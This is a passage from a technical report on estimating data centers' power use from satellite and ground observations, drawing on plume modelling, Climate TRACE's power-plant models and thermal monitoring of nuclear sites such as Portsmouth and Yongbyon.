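For a data center, an average might still be useful, since a limit on annual energy use doesn't require the exact draw at any moment. But the images would not be a fair sample of the year, because large plumes form mostly in cool or damp weather, when the site needs less electricity for cooling. The average could therefore miss the hot afternoons when facility power is highest. Dry coolers and air-cooled chillers don't produce these plumes.

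Satellites would also have a poorer view than eight cameras on the ground. The Vogtle team concluded that estimating a plume's volume with the Multispectral Thermal Imager would require a large, steady plume, two visible-light images from different angles, and the plume's shadow on the ground.

### What an outside observer would not know

In all of these experiments, the teams had information that an observer of a foreign data center would have to estimate or do without.

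Optical images can show the number of cells in a tower, their spacing and the width of the fans, but not the packing. CTTool requires the packing's depth and its surface area, which is about 14,200 square meters in an F-Area cell only 8.5 meters on each side. At the gas plant, Sobecki and colleagues knew the exact tower and fan models and the angle of the fan blades. An analyst could perhaps identify the manufacturer and look up similar products, but would not know whether the packing had clogged or been replaced.

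Water flow is harder to determine because the pipes and pumps are out of sight. The gas plant pumped a constant 13.9 cubic meters per second through its tower, and the team calculated the true heat from this flow and the water's measured temperature drop. CTTool can estimate an unknown flow from the area of the tower's deck. The estimate is plausible for a tower of that size, but it can't show whether the operator has slowed the pumps, as a data center may do when its computers are less busy.

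The gas plant's fans were also simpler because they all ran at one speed and the plant recorded which ones were on. Even so, the two papers by Sobecki's team give 5.8, 6.0 and 6.3 meters per second as the exhaust speed of the same tower, a spread of about 9%. Variable-speed fans would make the airflow even harder to estimate. Cells with their fans off had much smaller plumes in the simulations, although this was less obvious in the reconstructions from photographs.

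Weather data are available for most places, but perhaps not at the accuracy these methods need. Sobecki and colleagues did not use the weather station at the gas plant because a nearby forest affected its humidity and wind readings. They had eleven airports to choose from instead. A foreign site may have only one or two public stations nearby, and the site's exhaust could warm and dampen the air beside the towers without affecting those stations' readings.

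Most of the tests also took images from much closer than a satellite does. CTTool's example correction is for a camera about 107 meters above the tower, with pixels 13 centimeters across, which is fine enough for an analyst to distinguish the fan blades from the gaps between them. The HotSat satellites' 3.5-meter pixels are 27 times as wide, and one could cover most of the 4.1-meter opening of an F-Area cell and some of the deck.

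The managers of the nuclear plants helped voluntarily, and most of them wanted the satellite images to improve their own operations. Garrett and colleagues note that any manager could have ended the arrangement at any time. A country that had agreed to a power cap could give similar help by disclosing the tower model, the pump flow and the fan settings, none of which would reveal what its computers were doing. The other side would then need a way to verify those figures.

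## Estimating power-plant output from satellite images

The plume estimates in the previous section came from simulating the air and water vapor above a particular tower. Another approach is to train a statistical model to estimate output from satellite images, using thousands of images of plants whose output is on record. Climate TRACE, a coalition that tracks greenhouse gas emissions, uses such models to estimate how much electricity many of the world's large fossil-fuel plants generate.

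WattTime and TransitionZero, which helped found the coalition, started the work in 2019 with a grant from Google.org. According to WattTime's *Climate TRACE*, the aim was to cover regions with no public data on generation or emissions. A government checking a power cap would face a similar problem. *Towards Tracking the Emissions of Every Power Plant on the Planet* (Couture, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) describes the first models, which could only predict whether a plant was on or off. Later versions estimate how hard a plant is running. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (Couture and colleagues, 2024) details the method and its errors.

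### From a plume to a month of output

The models use water vapor from natural-draft cooling towers and from chimneys fitted with wet flue-gas desulfurization, a process that removes sulfur dioxide from the smoke and leaves it saturated with water. Tower plumes are usually larger and easier to see. The smoke itself is a poor guide because it is hard to see at efficient plants and those with pollution controls.

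The images come from three sets of satellites. PlanetScope, a fleet of about 130 small satellites, photographs a plant daily with pixels about 3 meters across. Europe's two Sentinel-2 satellites pass every five days, and their sharpest pixels are 10 meters across. Landsat 8 passes every 16 days with 30-meter pixels. Some of the models that use Landsat images also use the satellite's coarser thermal bands, but the method as a whole mostly measures white plumes in daylight rather than heat.

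For each plant, the team marked the cooling towers and desulfurization chimneys by hand, mainly in OpenStreetMap, a free online map. The models use only small image patches around these structures, because an image of the whole plant includes a lot of activity unrelated to generation.

Couture and colleagues trained two types of model on these patches:

- Gradient-boosted decision trees work from simple statistics, such as the average and spread of the pixel values in each patch. They also use the same statistics after subtracting a background made from 32 other images of the plant, so that a white roof is less likely to count as a plume.
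- Convolutional neural networks find their own patterns in the pixels. The team started from networks that other researchers had already trained to recognize land cover in aerial or satellite images.

The models estimate from each image whether the plant is on and what its capacity factor is, meaning its output as a share of its capacity. A 1,000 MW plant generating 600 MW has a capacity factor of 60%. The equivalent for a data center would be its power draw divided by its capacity. The team multiplies the capacity factor by the plant's capacity, which it takes from existing databases, to get output in megawatts. Any error in the listed capacity causes a proportional error in the output estimate.

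The training data are generation records, taken at least hourly, from the United States, Europe and Australia. The team matched each image to a record from within the previous hour and counted a plant as on if it was generating more than 5% of its capacity.

A separate linear regression uses averages of the single-image estimates to predict the plant's average capacity factor over the past 30 days. For cooling towers, it uses averages over the past 30, 60 and 180 days. The longer averages help when there are few recent images, and they also reflect how the plant usually runs.

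### Which plants and images the team used

Each training plant had at least 500 MW of capacity, at least half of it coal-fired. For the tower models, natural-draft towers had to provide at least 70% of the plant's cooling. For the chimney models, at least 90% of the plant's generation had to come from units with wet desulfurization. This left 74 plants for the tower models and 99 for the chimney models, with some plants in both groups.

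The team also removed cloudy images, but not too strictly, because software often mistakes large plumes for clouds. For chimneys, it dropped images taken in weather that hides plumes:

- at 14 °C or above, if the relative humidity was 26% or less
- at 24 °C or above, if the relative humidity was 36% or less
- at 32 °C or above, whatever the humidity

Together, the filters removed about 37% of the chimney images and 22% of the tower images, leaving about 96,000 chimney images and 76,000 tower images.

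One filter makes the chimney results look better than an outside observer could expect to get. The team dropped running plants from the training set if they repeatedly showed little or no chimney plume, since their desulfurization equipment was probably off or of a dry type. The team needed generation records to identify these plants, which would otherwise look idle.

### How large the errors were

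To test the models, the team divided the plants into four groups by location and estimated each plant's output with models trained on other groups. The table gives the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, as a percentage of the plant's capacity. The last column shows the error from always guessing the training plants' average. The single-image rows leave out Landsat 8, which did worse.

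| Plume source | Estimate | Model error | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | One image | 20–22% | 34% |
| Cooling tower | 30-day average | 15% | 27% |
| Chimney | One image | 26–30% | 34% |
| Chimney | 30-day average | 20% | 27% |

For a 1,000 MW plant with cooling towers, the 30-day estimate would typically be wrong by about 150 MW. The tower plants ran at 44% of capacity on average, so that error is about a third of a typical plant's output.

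The models were much better at telling whether a plant was on. For cooling towers seen by PlanetScope or Sentinel-2, they scored between 0.93 and 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing "on" scores 0.5. They did about as well with Sentinel-2's 10-meter pixels as with PlanetScope's sharper 3-meter ones. PlanetScope's main advantage was that it took more images.

Bełchatów, a coal plant of about 5,000 MW in Poland, has plumes from both cooling towers and chimneys. The tower model was more than twice as accurate there as the chimney model, according to Climate TRACE's *Bełchatów Power Station* (2024). When a plant has both kinds of plume, the team gives the tower estimate twice the weight.

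### What averaging can and can't fix

Plume size depends on the weather as well as on output, so an estimate from a single image can easily be wrong. Combining many images from a month cancels some of the weather's effects and captures more of the variation in the plant's output.

In the table, averaging over 30 days reduces the tower error from 20–22% to 15%, partly because monthly averages vary less than hourly output and are easier to guess. The model improves only slightly when compared with guessing the average. Its error was about 60% of the error from guessing for a single image, and about 55% for 30 days.

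Averaging images reduced the error much less than it would have if the errors in separate images were independent. For one group of plants, Couture and colleagues had an average of 836 observations per plant over four years, or about 17 a month. Averaging 17 independent errors of 20% would leave an error of about 5%, but the actual error was 15%. Most of that error therefore probably comes from factors that stay the same from image to image, such as the design of a plant's towers or its local climate. Annual estimates also improved little, with errors of 17% for the American training plants and 12% for the European ones.

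The time of day when the images are taken causes another error that averaging can't remove. All three sets of satellites pass over in the morning, at about 11 a.m. local time on average, so the models have no evening or night images. They can partly correct for this by learning how morning output relates to the monthly average. But 93% of the training plants are in the United States and Europe, and the relationship may be different elsewhere. In a country with a lot of solar power, for example, coal plants might run less in late morning than after dark, and the models would then underestimate their output.

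### Countries and plants outside the training set

Couture and colleagues also tested the models on plants not used for training. Some were in India and Türkiye, which supplied no training data. Others were in the training regions but had failed the stricter filters, for example because they were too small or used several types of cooling. For the 104 of these plants with cooling towers, the 30-day error rose from 15% to 20% of capacity, and the estimates were 7.5 percentage points too low on average. The on-or-off score fell to between 0.74 and 0.78 in a test with 42 plants.

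The annual results show how much this varied by country. They are compared with each country's average capacity factor for the plant's fuel.

| Plants | Number | Model error | Error from using national averages | Model's average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, training | 78 | 17% | 22% | −2 points |
| Europe, training | 59 | 12% | 20% | +4 points |
| Australia, training | 7 | 20% | 18% | −12 points |
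| Europe, other | 27 | 14% | 18% | +2 points |
| India | 50 | 14% | 20% | −3 points |
| Türkiye | 8 | 24% | 32% | 0 points |

India is the most encouraging case because the models did about as well there as in the United States, without any Indian training data. But their estimates of annual generation were less accurate, falling short by an average of 1.38 million megawatt-hours per plant, or about 160 MW of continuous output. A bias of 3 points is too small to explain this shortfall unless the underestimates were mostly at the larger plants.

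Australia did worse although it supplied training data. Its plants run at higher capacity factors than most of the others, and the models tend to give mid-range estimates for such plants. The problem is clearer in a group of three Turkish plants with chimney plumes, which ran at around 80% of capacity on average. The single-image estimates for them were 30 to 41 percentage points too low, about as wrong as always guessing the training average. In a preprint of their paper, Couture and colleagues suspect that the models failed because the training plants had run at only about 40–50% of capacity.

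Climate TRACE has since started blending the models' estimates with regional averages for each fuel, which would pull the estimates for unusual plants further toward the average. It publishes new estimates every month, and its November 2026 release covered emissions through September. The coalition also revises its methods and past estimates, so the 2024 error figures may not describe its current models.

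### An outside check

*Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and colleagues, 2024) compares Climate Trace's figures for American power plants with Gurney's database, built from chimney monitors and fuel records. It compares annual carbon dioxide emissions rather than electricity output, so the differences include errors in converting between the two.

For the 65 plants with plume-based estimates in 2019, the average difference from Gurney's figures was −1.1%, but the standard deviation was 46%, and only 28 estimates were within 20% of Gurney's. The total for all 65 plants was about 6% too low. Errors at individual sites could partly cancel in the total, which matters for a cap on a country's combined sites. They would cancel less in a country where the models have a consistent bias, as the Indian generation figures suggest can happen.

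The other 1,726 plants had no plume-based estimate, so Climate TRACE gave them the national average capacity factor for their fuel. These estimates were 50% too low on average, with a standard deviation of 118%, and only 9% were within 20%. Averages worked badly partly because many plants hardly run. Almost a third of the gas plants had a capacity factor of about 2%, while the national average that Climate TRACE used was about 33%.

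### Estimating output from a single image

Hanna, Mommert and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Learning for Estimating Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Satellite Imagery*, trained one neural network to outline a power plant's plume, identify its fuel and estimate its output from a Sentinel-2 image. Learning all three tasks together reduced the average error in the output estimates to 139 MW, compared with 225 MW for a network trained on output alone.

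The data set had 1,639 images from 2020 of 146 European plants, whose capacities ranged from 29 to 5,230 MW and averaged 1,177 MW. The 139 MW error is about 12% of that average. The average percentage error was 19%, which suggests that the errors were smaller in megawatts at small plants, although Hanna and colleagues do not report errors by plant size.

Some of the apparent improvement over Climate TRACE's single-image results may come from the two teams measuring error differently. Hanna and colleagues' root mean square error was 261 MW, or 22% of the average capacity, close to Climate TRACE's 20–22% for cooling towers. Hanna and colleagues' network also estimated megawatts directly, so it could do well on some measures by recognizing which plants were large. Plant size would explain much of the difference in output between plants, even if the plume added little.

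Adding temperature, humidity and wind data reduced the average error from 169 MW to 139 MW. Adding humidity alone reduced it to 142 MW, which fits Sobecki and colleagues' finding that humidity caused much of the difficulty in their plume-volume estimates.

### Would this work for data centers?

Data centers usually produce much smaller plumes than power plants. A coal plant typically sends somewhat more heat to its cooling tower than it delivers as electricity, so even the smallest plants in the training data, at 500 MW, would each reject perhaps 600 MW of heat through the tower at full output. A 100 MW data center rejects about 100 MW. The largest AI sites draw a gigawatt, so if they were entirely wet-cooled they could give off as much vapor as a big power plant. But the vapor would come from many small fans instead of a few huge towers. At the airflow in the earlier example, a gigawatt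 would take about 120 fans like those on the Google building in Omaha. Couture and colleagues did not train a model on mechanical-draft towers, and the weaker results for chimneys suggest that smaller plumes are harder to use.

Many data centers have no plume because they use dry coolers or air-cooled chillers. Even among power plants, the method covers only 1,042, or about 3% of the world's total, although these produce about 32% of the sector's carbon dioxide. For a data center without a plume, an observer could use an industry average, as Climate TRACE does for power plants, but that estimate would be the same whether or not the site was breaking a power cap. At a site with both wet and dry cooling, the plume might shrink only because the operator had switched to the dry coolers.

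A data center's steadier load would help in one way. If a site draws nearly the same power all day, a morning image represents the evening fairly well. (This would be less true of a site that answers users' requests, since demand varies with the time of day.)

But a steady load also makes the images less useful, because a guess is more likely to be close. Assuming that every site ran at 70% of capacity would be accurate to within 10 percentage points for any site in Epoch AI's typical range of 60–80%, while the best 30-day plume estimates for power plants had a typical error of 15 points. The images would mainly help with unusual sites, such as a new one that had not yet started up or one that was mostly idle, where the models' ability to tell on from off could be valuable.

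Without retraining, the existing models would probably also underestimate power use at busy data centers. They were trained on plants that run at less than half of capacity on average, and they underestimated output at the Turkish plants that ran at about 80%. A busy AI site could appear to be well under its power cap when it was over it.

New training data could fix that bias, but each image needs a power reading from about the same time, and there are almost no public hourly records of data centers' power draw. Power plants, in contrast, report their hourly output to environmental regulators and electricity markets. The team could not train on India's power plants because India publishes only daily figures, so monthly electricity bills for data centers would not be enough either.

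Countries that agreed to a power cap could require some sites to share hourly meter readings. If 74 data centers did so, the same number as in the tower training set, collecting one image of each per day would take almost three years to match the 76,000 tower images, even if clouds never blocked the view. By then the newest sites might use different cooling equipment. Climate TRACE's models assume that a plant's equipment stays the same, but AI campuses expand quickly, so a 180-day average might include months when half the buildings did not exist.

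It might be more practical to install a meter at one site for a few months and fit a model to that site alone. This could remove much of the error from differences between sites, which seem to cause most of the error left after averaging. The model would then be useful mainly for detecting later changes, and only while the operator ran the cooling equipment the same way.

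## Monitoring reactors and enrichment plants by their heat

Climate TRACE needed thousands of images and years of public records to estimate the electricity output of power plants. Analysts who monitor nuclear weapons programs have far less data, but they usually only need to know whether a facility is running. Their work is a close precedent for checking a power cap because they also observe foreign sites whose owners may not cooperate.

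### Plumes, warm water and hot roofs

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Reactors make plutonium and release a lot of heat in the process. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a uranium weapon. The older plants use gaseous diffusion, in which electric compressors push uranium gas through a series of porous barriers. Each barrier separates the isotopes only slightly, so a plant needs thousands of compressors and a huge amount of electricity.

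In 1998, governments agreed to negotiate a treaty that would ban making plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons. In *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, Zhang and von Hippel (2000) examined whether commercial satellites could help confirm that reactors and diffusion plants had closed. They considered three signs of operation: vapor plumes from cooling towers, warm water flowing into lakes and rivers, and hot roofs.

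*Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification* (Zhang, 2000) describes a declassified 1971 picture from Corona, an American spy satellite program, that shows two Soviet reactors at Tomsk-7. The plumes over their natural-draft cooling towers are clearly visible at a resolution of 1.8 meters. The reactors produced about 1,200 and 1,900 MW of heat on average over their lifetimes.

Zhang also includes a Landsat image of the Portsmouth diffusion plant in Ohio, which had mechanical-draft towers like those at some data centers. The plant's plumes are visible even with 30-meter pixels. But the plant could draw more than 2,000 MW, and the temperature that day stayed below −7 °C, which favors large plumes.

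Warm water can be easier to detect because it spreads over a large area. Zhang estimates that a cooling pond needs 2 to 8 square kilometers of surface to get rid of 1,000 MW of heat. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Landsat thermal images showed that warm water had stopped flowing into the pond the four reactors shared, which meant all four had shut down. While the reactors were running, the warm water had covered more than 10 square kilometers.

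Occasional images are enough for this kind of monitoring because nuclear plants work slowly. A reactor needs at least several weeks to make a useful concentration of plutonium in its fuel, and a diffusion plant takes two to three months to reach steady production of weapons-grade uranium. A data center can change its power draw within minutes, so occasional images can miss those changes.

Smaller plants are harder to detect. The diffusion plant at Lanzhou in China would have drawn about 86 MW at maximum capacity, similar to a large data center. Zhang expected that Landsat 5, with thermal pixels 120 meters across, might miss its hot roof, but that newer satellites with pixels of 60 to 90 meters would detect it. Centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium by spinning the gas, use about a tenth as much electricity for the same amount of enrichment. Zhang thought detecting their roofs would take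 20-meter pixels and a temperature accuracy of 0.1 °C. The HotSat satellites easily meet the first requirement, but their stated sensitivity of 2 °C falls well short of the second.

### The roofs at Portsmouth

Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, studied Portsmouth's roofs in more detail. The plant resembled a data center in that its buildings were full of electrical equipment and most of the heat left through separate cooling towers.

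Bernstein found about 200 Landsat 5 images of the plant from 1988 to 1998. Clouds, corrupted data and missing previews ruled out all but 50, or about five a year. He analyzed one from February 1991 and another from March 1994. Each of the three main buildings covered only eight or nine thermal pixels. The table shows how much warmer each roof was than the scene average.

| Building | Enrichment stages | Roof area | Above scene average, 1991 | Above scene average, 1994 |
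|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 640 | 13 hectares | 11.8 °C | 21.7 °C |
| 330 | 1,100 | 13 hectares | 11.6 °C | 19.7 °C |
| 326 | 2,280 | 11.4 hectares | 11.1 °C | 17.7 °C |

The roofs stood out clearly in both images. They were closer to the temperature of their surroundings in 1991 than in 1994, mainly because the 1991 image was taken on a windy day and the 1994 image on a calm one. Bernstein concluded that thermal images taken in clear weather could very likely show that a large diffusion plant was running for most of the year. But he had no image of the plant fully shut down. The sun heats a large hollow building more than the ground around it, so even an idle building would look warm in a daytime image.

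To check how much of the warmth came from inside, Bernstein calculated the temperature at which a roof would lose heat to the outdoor air as fast as it received heat from the building:

k × (T_inside − T_roof) ÷ d = h × (T_roof − T_air) + emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × (T_roof⁴ − T_air⁴)

The left side is the heat that passes through each square meter of roof. The right side is the heat that the roof gives off, first by warming the air and then by radiation. Temperatures in the radiation term are in kelvins. Bernstein used these inputs:

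- 60 °C for the air under the ceiling (T_inside), based partly on conversations with plant officials
- 0.1 meters for the roof's thickness (d)
- 0.5 watts per meter per °C for how well the roof conducts heat (k)
- 10 watts per square meter per °C for heat loss to still air (h)
- 0.9 for the roof's emissivity

With outdoor air at 4 °C, the equation gives a roof temperature of about 18 °C. Bernstein estimated that sunshine would raise this to 23 °C, within the 22 to 26 °C range he measured in 1994. For 1991, he calculated that a wind of 6.7 meters per second would cool the roof by about 14 °C. He called the good match with the images fortuitous because he did not know how much sunlight the roofs absorbed and had chosen a wind speed that fitted.

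### How much of the plant's power the roofs revealed

The same equation gives the heat that passed through the roof. With the roof at 18 °C, this is 0.5 × (60 − 18) ÷ 0.1, or 210 watts per square meter. Over the 13 hectares of building 333, that comes to about 27 MW.

This is a lot of heat, but it accounts for only a small part of the electricity the plant used. Zhang gives Portsmouth's draw at full capacity as about 2,260 MW. The roofs of all three buildings would have passed about 79 MW, or 3.5% of that. The plant may have been drawing less when the satellite passed over, but even at half its full draw, the share would be only 7%. Zhang reports that more than 90% of a diffusion plant's electricity becomes heat that leaves through its cooling towers or cooling water. Some of the rest left Portsmouth as hot air through roof vents, which the equation ignores.

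An observer who treated the roof heat as the plant's total power would therefore have underestimated that power by a factor of nearly 30. The share of the power that leaves through the roof changes with the weather, so multiplying by 30 would not fix the estimate. On a 35 °C day, Bernstein's equation gives a roof temperature of 41 °C, and only 95 watts per square meter pass through the roof, compared with 210 on the cold day. The plant could be drawing the same power on both days.

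The equation does not include the plant's power. The roof responds to the temperature under the ceiling, which depends on ventilation as well as the equipment. If operators kept that temperature constant as the load changed, the roof would look the same, much as variable-speed fans can keep a dry cooler's exhaust at a steady temperature.

Data centers would be harder to judge by their roof temperatures because computer halls are much cooler than 60 °C. If the air under the ceiling were at 30 °C, a roof like Portsmouth's would be only about 1 °C warmer than the outdoor air on a 25 °C day, a difference that sunshine could easily hide.

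### One building mostly switched off

Portsmouth provided an unusual test because its operators had changed how they used one building. Building 326 had handled the last steps of making highly enriched uranium, which the plant stopped producing in November 1992. According to plant records, 85 to 90% of the stages running there in 1991 were off in 1994.

In the 1991 image, the roof of building 326 was 0.6 °C cooler than that of building 333, where activity changed little. In 1994, it was 4.0 °C cooler. Bernstein describes this as a shift of about 4 °C, although subtracting one gap from the other gives 3.4 °C. It is in the direction one would expect, but he would not call it conclusive:

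- The satellite's large pixels mixed each roof with its cooler surroundings, and the image supplier had smoothed the data. Together, these effects could have made building 326 look up to about 2 °C too cool.
- A 5% change in one roof's emissivity would shift its apparent temperature by another 2 to 3 °C. Nobody had measured the emissivity of the roofs.
- The wind in 1991 may have cooled the roofs unevenly and could have blown steam across them.

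In Bernstein's figures, a gap of 2 °C also opened between buildings 333 and 330, although he reports no similar shutdown in building 330. About half of the apparent signal could therefore have come from something other than switching equipment off.

Even if the whole shift was real, it was small compared with the change in activity. With most of its stages off, building 326 was still 17.7 °C warmer than the scene average, an excess only 18% smaller than building 333's. An observer who assumed that a roof's extra warmth was proportional to the power used inside would have mistaken the shutdown for a minor reduction.

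Bernstein thought a shift of several degrees would probably be detectable if analysts measured the roofs' emissivity from time to time and used higher-resolution images taken only on clear, calm days. The emissivity measurements would need someone on site. Night images would remove most of the sun's effect.

### North Korea's reactors

Analysts of North Korea have no such help, because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have not been in the country since April 2009. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that the agency was still relying on satellite images and open sources in November 2026.

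North Korea's main nuclear complex, Yongbyon, has two reactors of about the right size to compare with data centers. The older one, known as the 5 MWe reactor after its electrical output, produces up to about 25 MW of heat. The newer one, the Experimental Light Water Reactor, has a design output of 100 MW of heat. Both take cooling water from the Kuryong River and return it warmer.

HotSat-1 took a series of thermal images of the site in late 2023, when the newer reactor seemed to be starting up. *North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024), published by 38 North, a website that specializes in North Korea, compares them with ordinary satellite photographs. The older reactor was clearly running. Its buildings were hot, steam was rising from its turbine hall, and warm water was flowing into the river.

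The evidence for the newer reactor was more ambiguous. The newer reactor was discharging more and warmer water than the older one, but its dome and turbine hall looked much cooler than the older reactor's buildings. The only other clear heat source was its electrical switchyard. SatVu's *Use case* (2024) describes the images from November 23 and December 6 more simply, as showing activity at both reactors, but SatVu sells the images and based much of its account on 38 North's work.

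38 North offered two explanations. North Korea might have been testing the cooling system with a temporary heater, using grid power that warmed the switchyard. Or the reactor might have been running at low power during its first months. 38 North's estimate of a "reduced power level" comes from the second explanation, and it did not give a figure in megawatts.

The cool dome is weak evidence of low power because, as at Portsmouth, most of the waste heat leaves elsewhere, in this case through the river water. The newer reactor also has a containment wall about 0.9 meters thick, which the older one lacks, but 38 North doubted that the wall could hide most of the heat. The warm discharge is also an imperfect measure of the newer reactor's power, because that reactor is downstream and may have been taking in water that the older one had already warmed.

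Other analysts were more confident that the reactor had started. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) describes a strong and almost continuous flow of water from mid-October 2023. In cold weather that December, the water melted river ice and gave off steam. The agency took this as a sign that the reactor had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, but said it could not confirm any facility's status without access to the site. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes a project that used HotSat-1 images to assess a previously dormant North Korean reactor as "now likely operational".

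### How often the on-or-off answer was right

*Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, a study by Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, tested the coarser Landsat images more systematically. It compared 29 thermal images from January 2022 to March 2024 with what other sources reported about the site.

Beyond Parallel found strong heat at one or both reactors in eight of the months, and never when the reactors were known to be off. But in seven other months, the heat was weak or sometimes indistinguishable, although at least one reactor was reportedly running. The team concluded that strong heat is good evidence that a reactor is running, but that a lack of heat doesn't reliably show it has stopped.

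The absence of false alarms is limited evidence of reliability because the study describes only three interruptions. False alarms also seem possible with this kind of image. In December 2016 and January 2017, years before the newer reactor started, the raised temperatures over the older reactor extended over the newer one. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Facility* (2017) suggests that steam from the older reactor, winter heating or the weather may have been the cause.

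The results for Yongbyon's centrifuge plant were worse. Beyond Parallel found strong heat there in 12 months and weak or no heat in 14, although a United Nations panel had assessed that the plant was running continuously from at least February 2022 to February 2024. The weak months included every December, January and February in the study. According to Bernstein's equation, heat from inside should stand out more in cold weather, so this pattern suggests that the images mostly recorded the sun's heat on the plant's dark roofs.

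### Did anyone derive a power level?

None of these studies estimated a reactor's power in megawatts. Ha, Jeong and Koh (2024) came closest in *Assessing Yongbyon Reactor Operations Using Landsat Thermal Infrared Satellite Imagery*. They used five Landsat images to measure the difference in river temperature between areas near the newer reactor's water intake and outlet, which is one of the quantities such an estimate would need.

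On the two days when optical images showed water flowing out, the outlet was 2.2 to 2.8 °C warmer than the intake. On the three days without a visible or likely discharge, it was 0.45 to 1.4 °C warmer. The two ranges don't overlap, but the team's most accurate method had an error of about 1.1 °C for each temperature. If the errors at the intake and outlet were in opposite directions, the difference could be wrong by about 2.2 °C, almost as much as the differences measured on the days with discharge.

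Converting the temperature rise to megawatts would require the water's flow rate, just as calculating a dry cooler's heat requires its airflow. A rise of 2.5 °C would mean 100 MW if the reactor were discharging about 9.5 cubic meters of water per second, but only 25 MW at a quarter of that flow. Even if the higher flow were known exactly, an error of ±2.2 °C in the temperature rise would put the estimate anywhere from 12 to 188 MW. The calculation also assumes that the river near the outlet is the same temperature as the discharged water, but each 100-meter pixel blends the discharge with the rest of the river and its banks.

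Earlier, in *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility*, Liu and Bermudez (2017) had also considered it impossible to estimate the older reactor's power level, though they concluded from a plume of water that it was very likely running again.

The images can provide a record of when a reactor was on. Burkhard and Bridges (2025), in *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site*, report an IAEA assessment that the newer reactor ran for about 70% of the time between August 2024 and August 2025. They could see its discharge until August 8, 2025, and then consistently again from November 24. But they did not know its operating power, so they could not determine how much plutonium it had made. They say only that it may have produced several kilograms, and that it could produce as much as about 20 kilograms a year.

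A limit on a data center's annual energy use would run into the same problem. A site with a capacity of 100 MW that was on for 70% of the year would use about 613,000 megawatt-hours at full power but about 245,000 at 40 MW. A perfect record of when the site was on would be the same in both cases.

### Sizing a plant from its floor space and cooling units

Analysts estimate the capacity of North Korea's enrichment plants without using heat. *Keeping up with the Kangs* (Lair, 2026) describes a small addition that appeared in satellite images of the older centrifuge plant at Yongbyon in autumn 2026. Lair and his colleagues are probably right that it is meant for centrifuges, since the open floor plan suggests that use rather than offices, but they acknowledge that the images can't confirm this. They estimate how many centrifuges it could hold from how tightly North Korea has packed them elsewhere.

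Estimates of centrifuge numbers based on floor area can vary a lot. By the team's figures, an annex at another site, Kangson, fits 1,968 centrifuges into 837 square meters, while one hall at Yongbyon uses 1,488 square meters for the same number. Using the wrong hall as a guide would put the estimate off by a factor of almost 1.8. The team also needed information from inside, including photographs North Korea had released and an American scientist's recollections of a 2010 visit.

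Cooling equipment has been a useful but unreliable clue. Burkhard and Bridges report that the older Yongbyon plant went from three visible cooling units to six when North Korea doubled the plant's floor space in 2013. By the end of 2021, all six were gone, and it is unclear how the plant has kept its temperature constant since. The United Nations panel assessed that the plant was running throughout the following two years, but an analyst relying on the cooling units alone might have concluded that it had closed.

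(During the Cold War, American analysts also estimated the power of Soviet enrichment plants from the lines that supplied them with electricity.)

### Images as a reason to inspect

Neither Bernstein nor Zhang proposed verifying a nuclear agreement by satellite alone. Bernstein suggested using thermal images to reduce how often inspectors visit, to prepare them for a visit, or to trigger one when something looks wrong. An image doesn't need to prove a violation to trigger an inspection, so even an inconclusive shift like the one at building 326 could be useful.

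Zhang expected satellites to be most useful for checking that declared plants had stayed closed. They could also help find undeclared plants, since a suspicious image could lead to a special inspection with sampling on the ground. This approach would be less intrusive than regular visits, which some governments might refuse near sensitive military work. Companies and governments could have similar worries about inspectors in an AI data center.

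But Zhang considered satellites less useful for plants that an agreement allowed to keep running, because it could be hard to tell from above whether their purpose was civilian or military. Most sites under a power cap would be in this group, since they could run legally and the dispute would be over how much power they used. An agreement that required some data centers to shut down completely would be closer to the nuclear cases, because any clear sign of operation would be a reason to investigate.

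Concealment would make this monitoring harder. In *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants*, Zhang and von Hippel limited their favorable conclusion to cases without significant concealment.

A trigger is also useful only if someone can follow it up. At Yongbyon in late 2023, inspectors with access could have found out whether the newer reactor was running or only being tested. Without inspectors there, analysts had to wait for more images, and two years later they still did not know the reactor's power.

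## Estimating data-center capacity by counting cooling equipment

Lair and his colleagues sized a North Korean enrichment building from its floor space rather than its heat. Epoch AI does something similar for AI data centers, but it counts the outdoor cooling machines and calculates how much heat they could remove. Its method is the most developed public one, and its database covers 96 sites with a combined facility power capacity of about 19.6 gigawatts. Because the method relies on ordinary photographs, it estimates a site's power capacity rather than its actual electricity use.

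### From a photograph to megawatts

The analyst first has to be sure that a large building is a data center, since warehouses and factories can look much the same. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. The estimate then takes five steps:

1. The analyst identifies the type of cooling equipment.
2. The analyst counts the units and measures features such as the number of fans on each unit, the diameter of the fans and the floor space the unit covers.
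3. A regression, which is a formula fitted to existing data, converts those features into the cooling capacity of one unit.
4. Multiplying by the number of units and dividing by a "cooling overhead" gives the IT power capacity.
5. Multiplying the IT power by the peak PUE gives the facility power capacity.

The last two steps are:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

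facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI fitted its regressions to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. It estimates the capacity of an air-cooled chiller from the number of fans and uses a different model for cooling towers.

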